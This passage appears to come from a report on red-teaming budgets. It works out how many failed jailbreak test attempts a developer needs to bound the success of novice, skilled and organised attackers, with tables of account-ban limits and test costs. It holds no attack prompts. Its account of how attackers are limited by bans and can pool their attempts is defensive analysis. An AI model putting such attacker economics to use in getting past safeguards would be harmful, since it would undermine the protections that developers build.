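A developer can estimate how much testing it needs by working out how many attempts the attacker it wants to stop could make before running out of money or accounts. In this example, a request costs 8 cents, an account costs $20, and each request has a 1% chance of getting the account banned, so an account lasts about 100 requests. The budgets come from RAND, and the numbers of accounts are assumptions.

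| Attacker | Money | Accounts | Attempts the money would buy | Attempts the accounts allow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | $1,000 | 1 | 12,250 | 100 |
| Skilled individual | $10,000 | 10 | 122,500 | 1,000 |
| Organised group | $1 million | 5,000 | 11.25 million | 500,000 |

All three attackers run out of accounts long before they run out of money. If the provider never banned anyone, the novice could make 12,250 attempts instead of 100. A provider that doesn't ban attackers has to prepare for over 100 times as many attempts from the same person.

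Defenders need to make far more test attempts than the attacker could. If 1,000 test attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3% by the rule of three. At that rate, a skilled individual with 1,000 attempts would succeed 95% of the time.

Suppose the developer wants to be 95% confident that an attacker with N attempts has at most a 10% chance of success. The success rate per attempt, p, must satisfy

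1 − (1 − p)^N ≤ 0.1

which means that p can be at most about 0.105/N. To show this, the developer needs about 3/p failed attempts and no successes, which is 3N/0.105, or roughly 28 times N.

| Attacker | Attempts | Failed test attempts needed | Fees at 8 cents each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 100 | 2,800 | $224 |
| Skilled individual | 1,000 | 28,000 | $2,240 |
| Organised group | 500,000 | 14 million | $1.12 million |

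These figures are for an attacker who will accept an answer to any question on a list of dangerous ones and picks one at random each time. If the attacker wants one particular answer, the developer has to run the test separately for each question. For 100 questions and a skilled individual, that would take 2.8 million attempts and cost $224,000. Extrapolating from a smaller test would save most of this, but only for attacks that repeat the same method.

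Better testers can also reduce the number of attempts needed. If they know how the filters work, and each of their attempts is ten times as likely to succeed as the attacker's, they need only a tenth as many. To match the skilled individual's 28,000 attempts, they would need 2,800, which a team with a few days and a shared connection could manage. This is the best argument for giving testers inside knowledge when time is short. Matching an organised group would still take 1.4 million attempts, so a developer would do better to hire experts to look for new methods than to count failures.

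Attackers who share what they learn should count as one attacker. Fifty novices in the same chat group have 5,000 attempts between them, so a developer would need 140,000 failed attempts to be as confident about the group as about one novice.

The calculation doesn't apply to an attacker who copies a jailbreak that already works, because they may need only one attempt. To prepare for that attacker, the developer should test each new release against every public jailbreak it can find.
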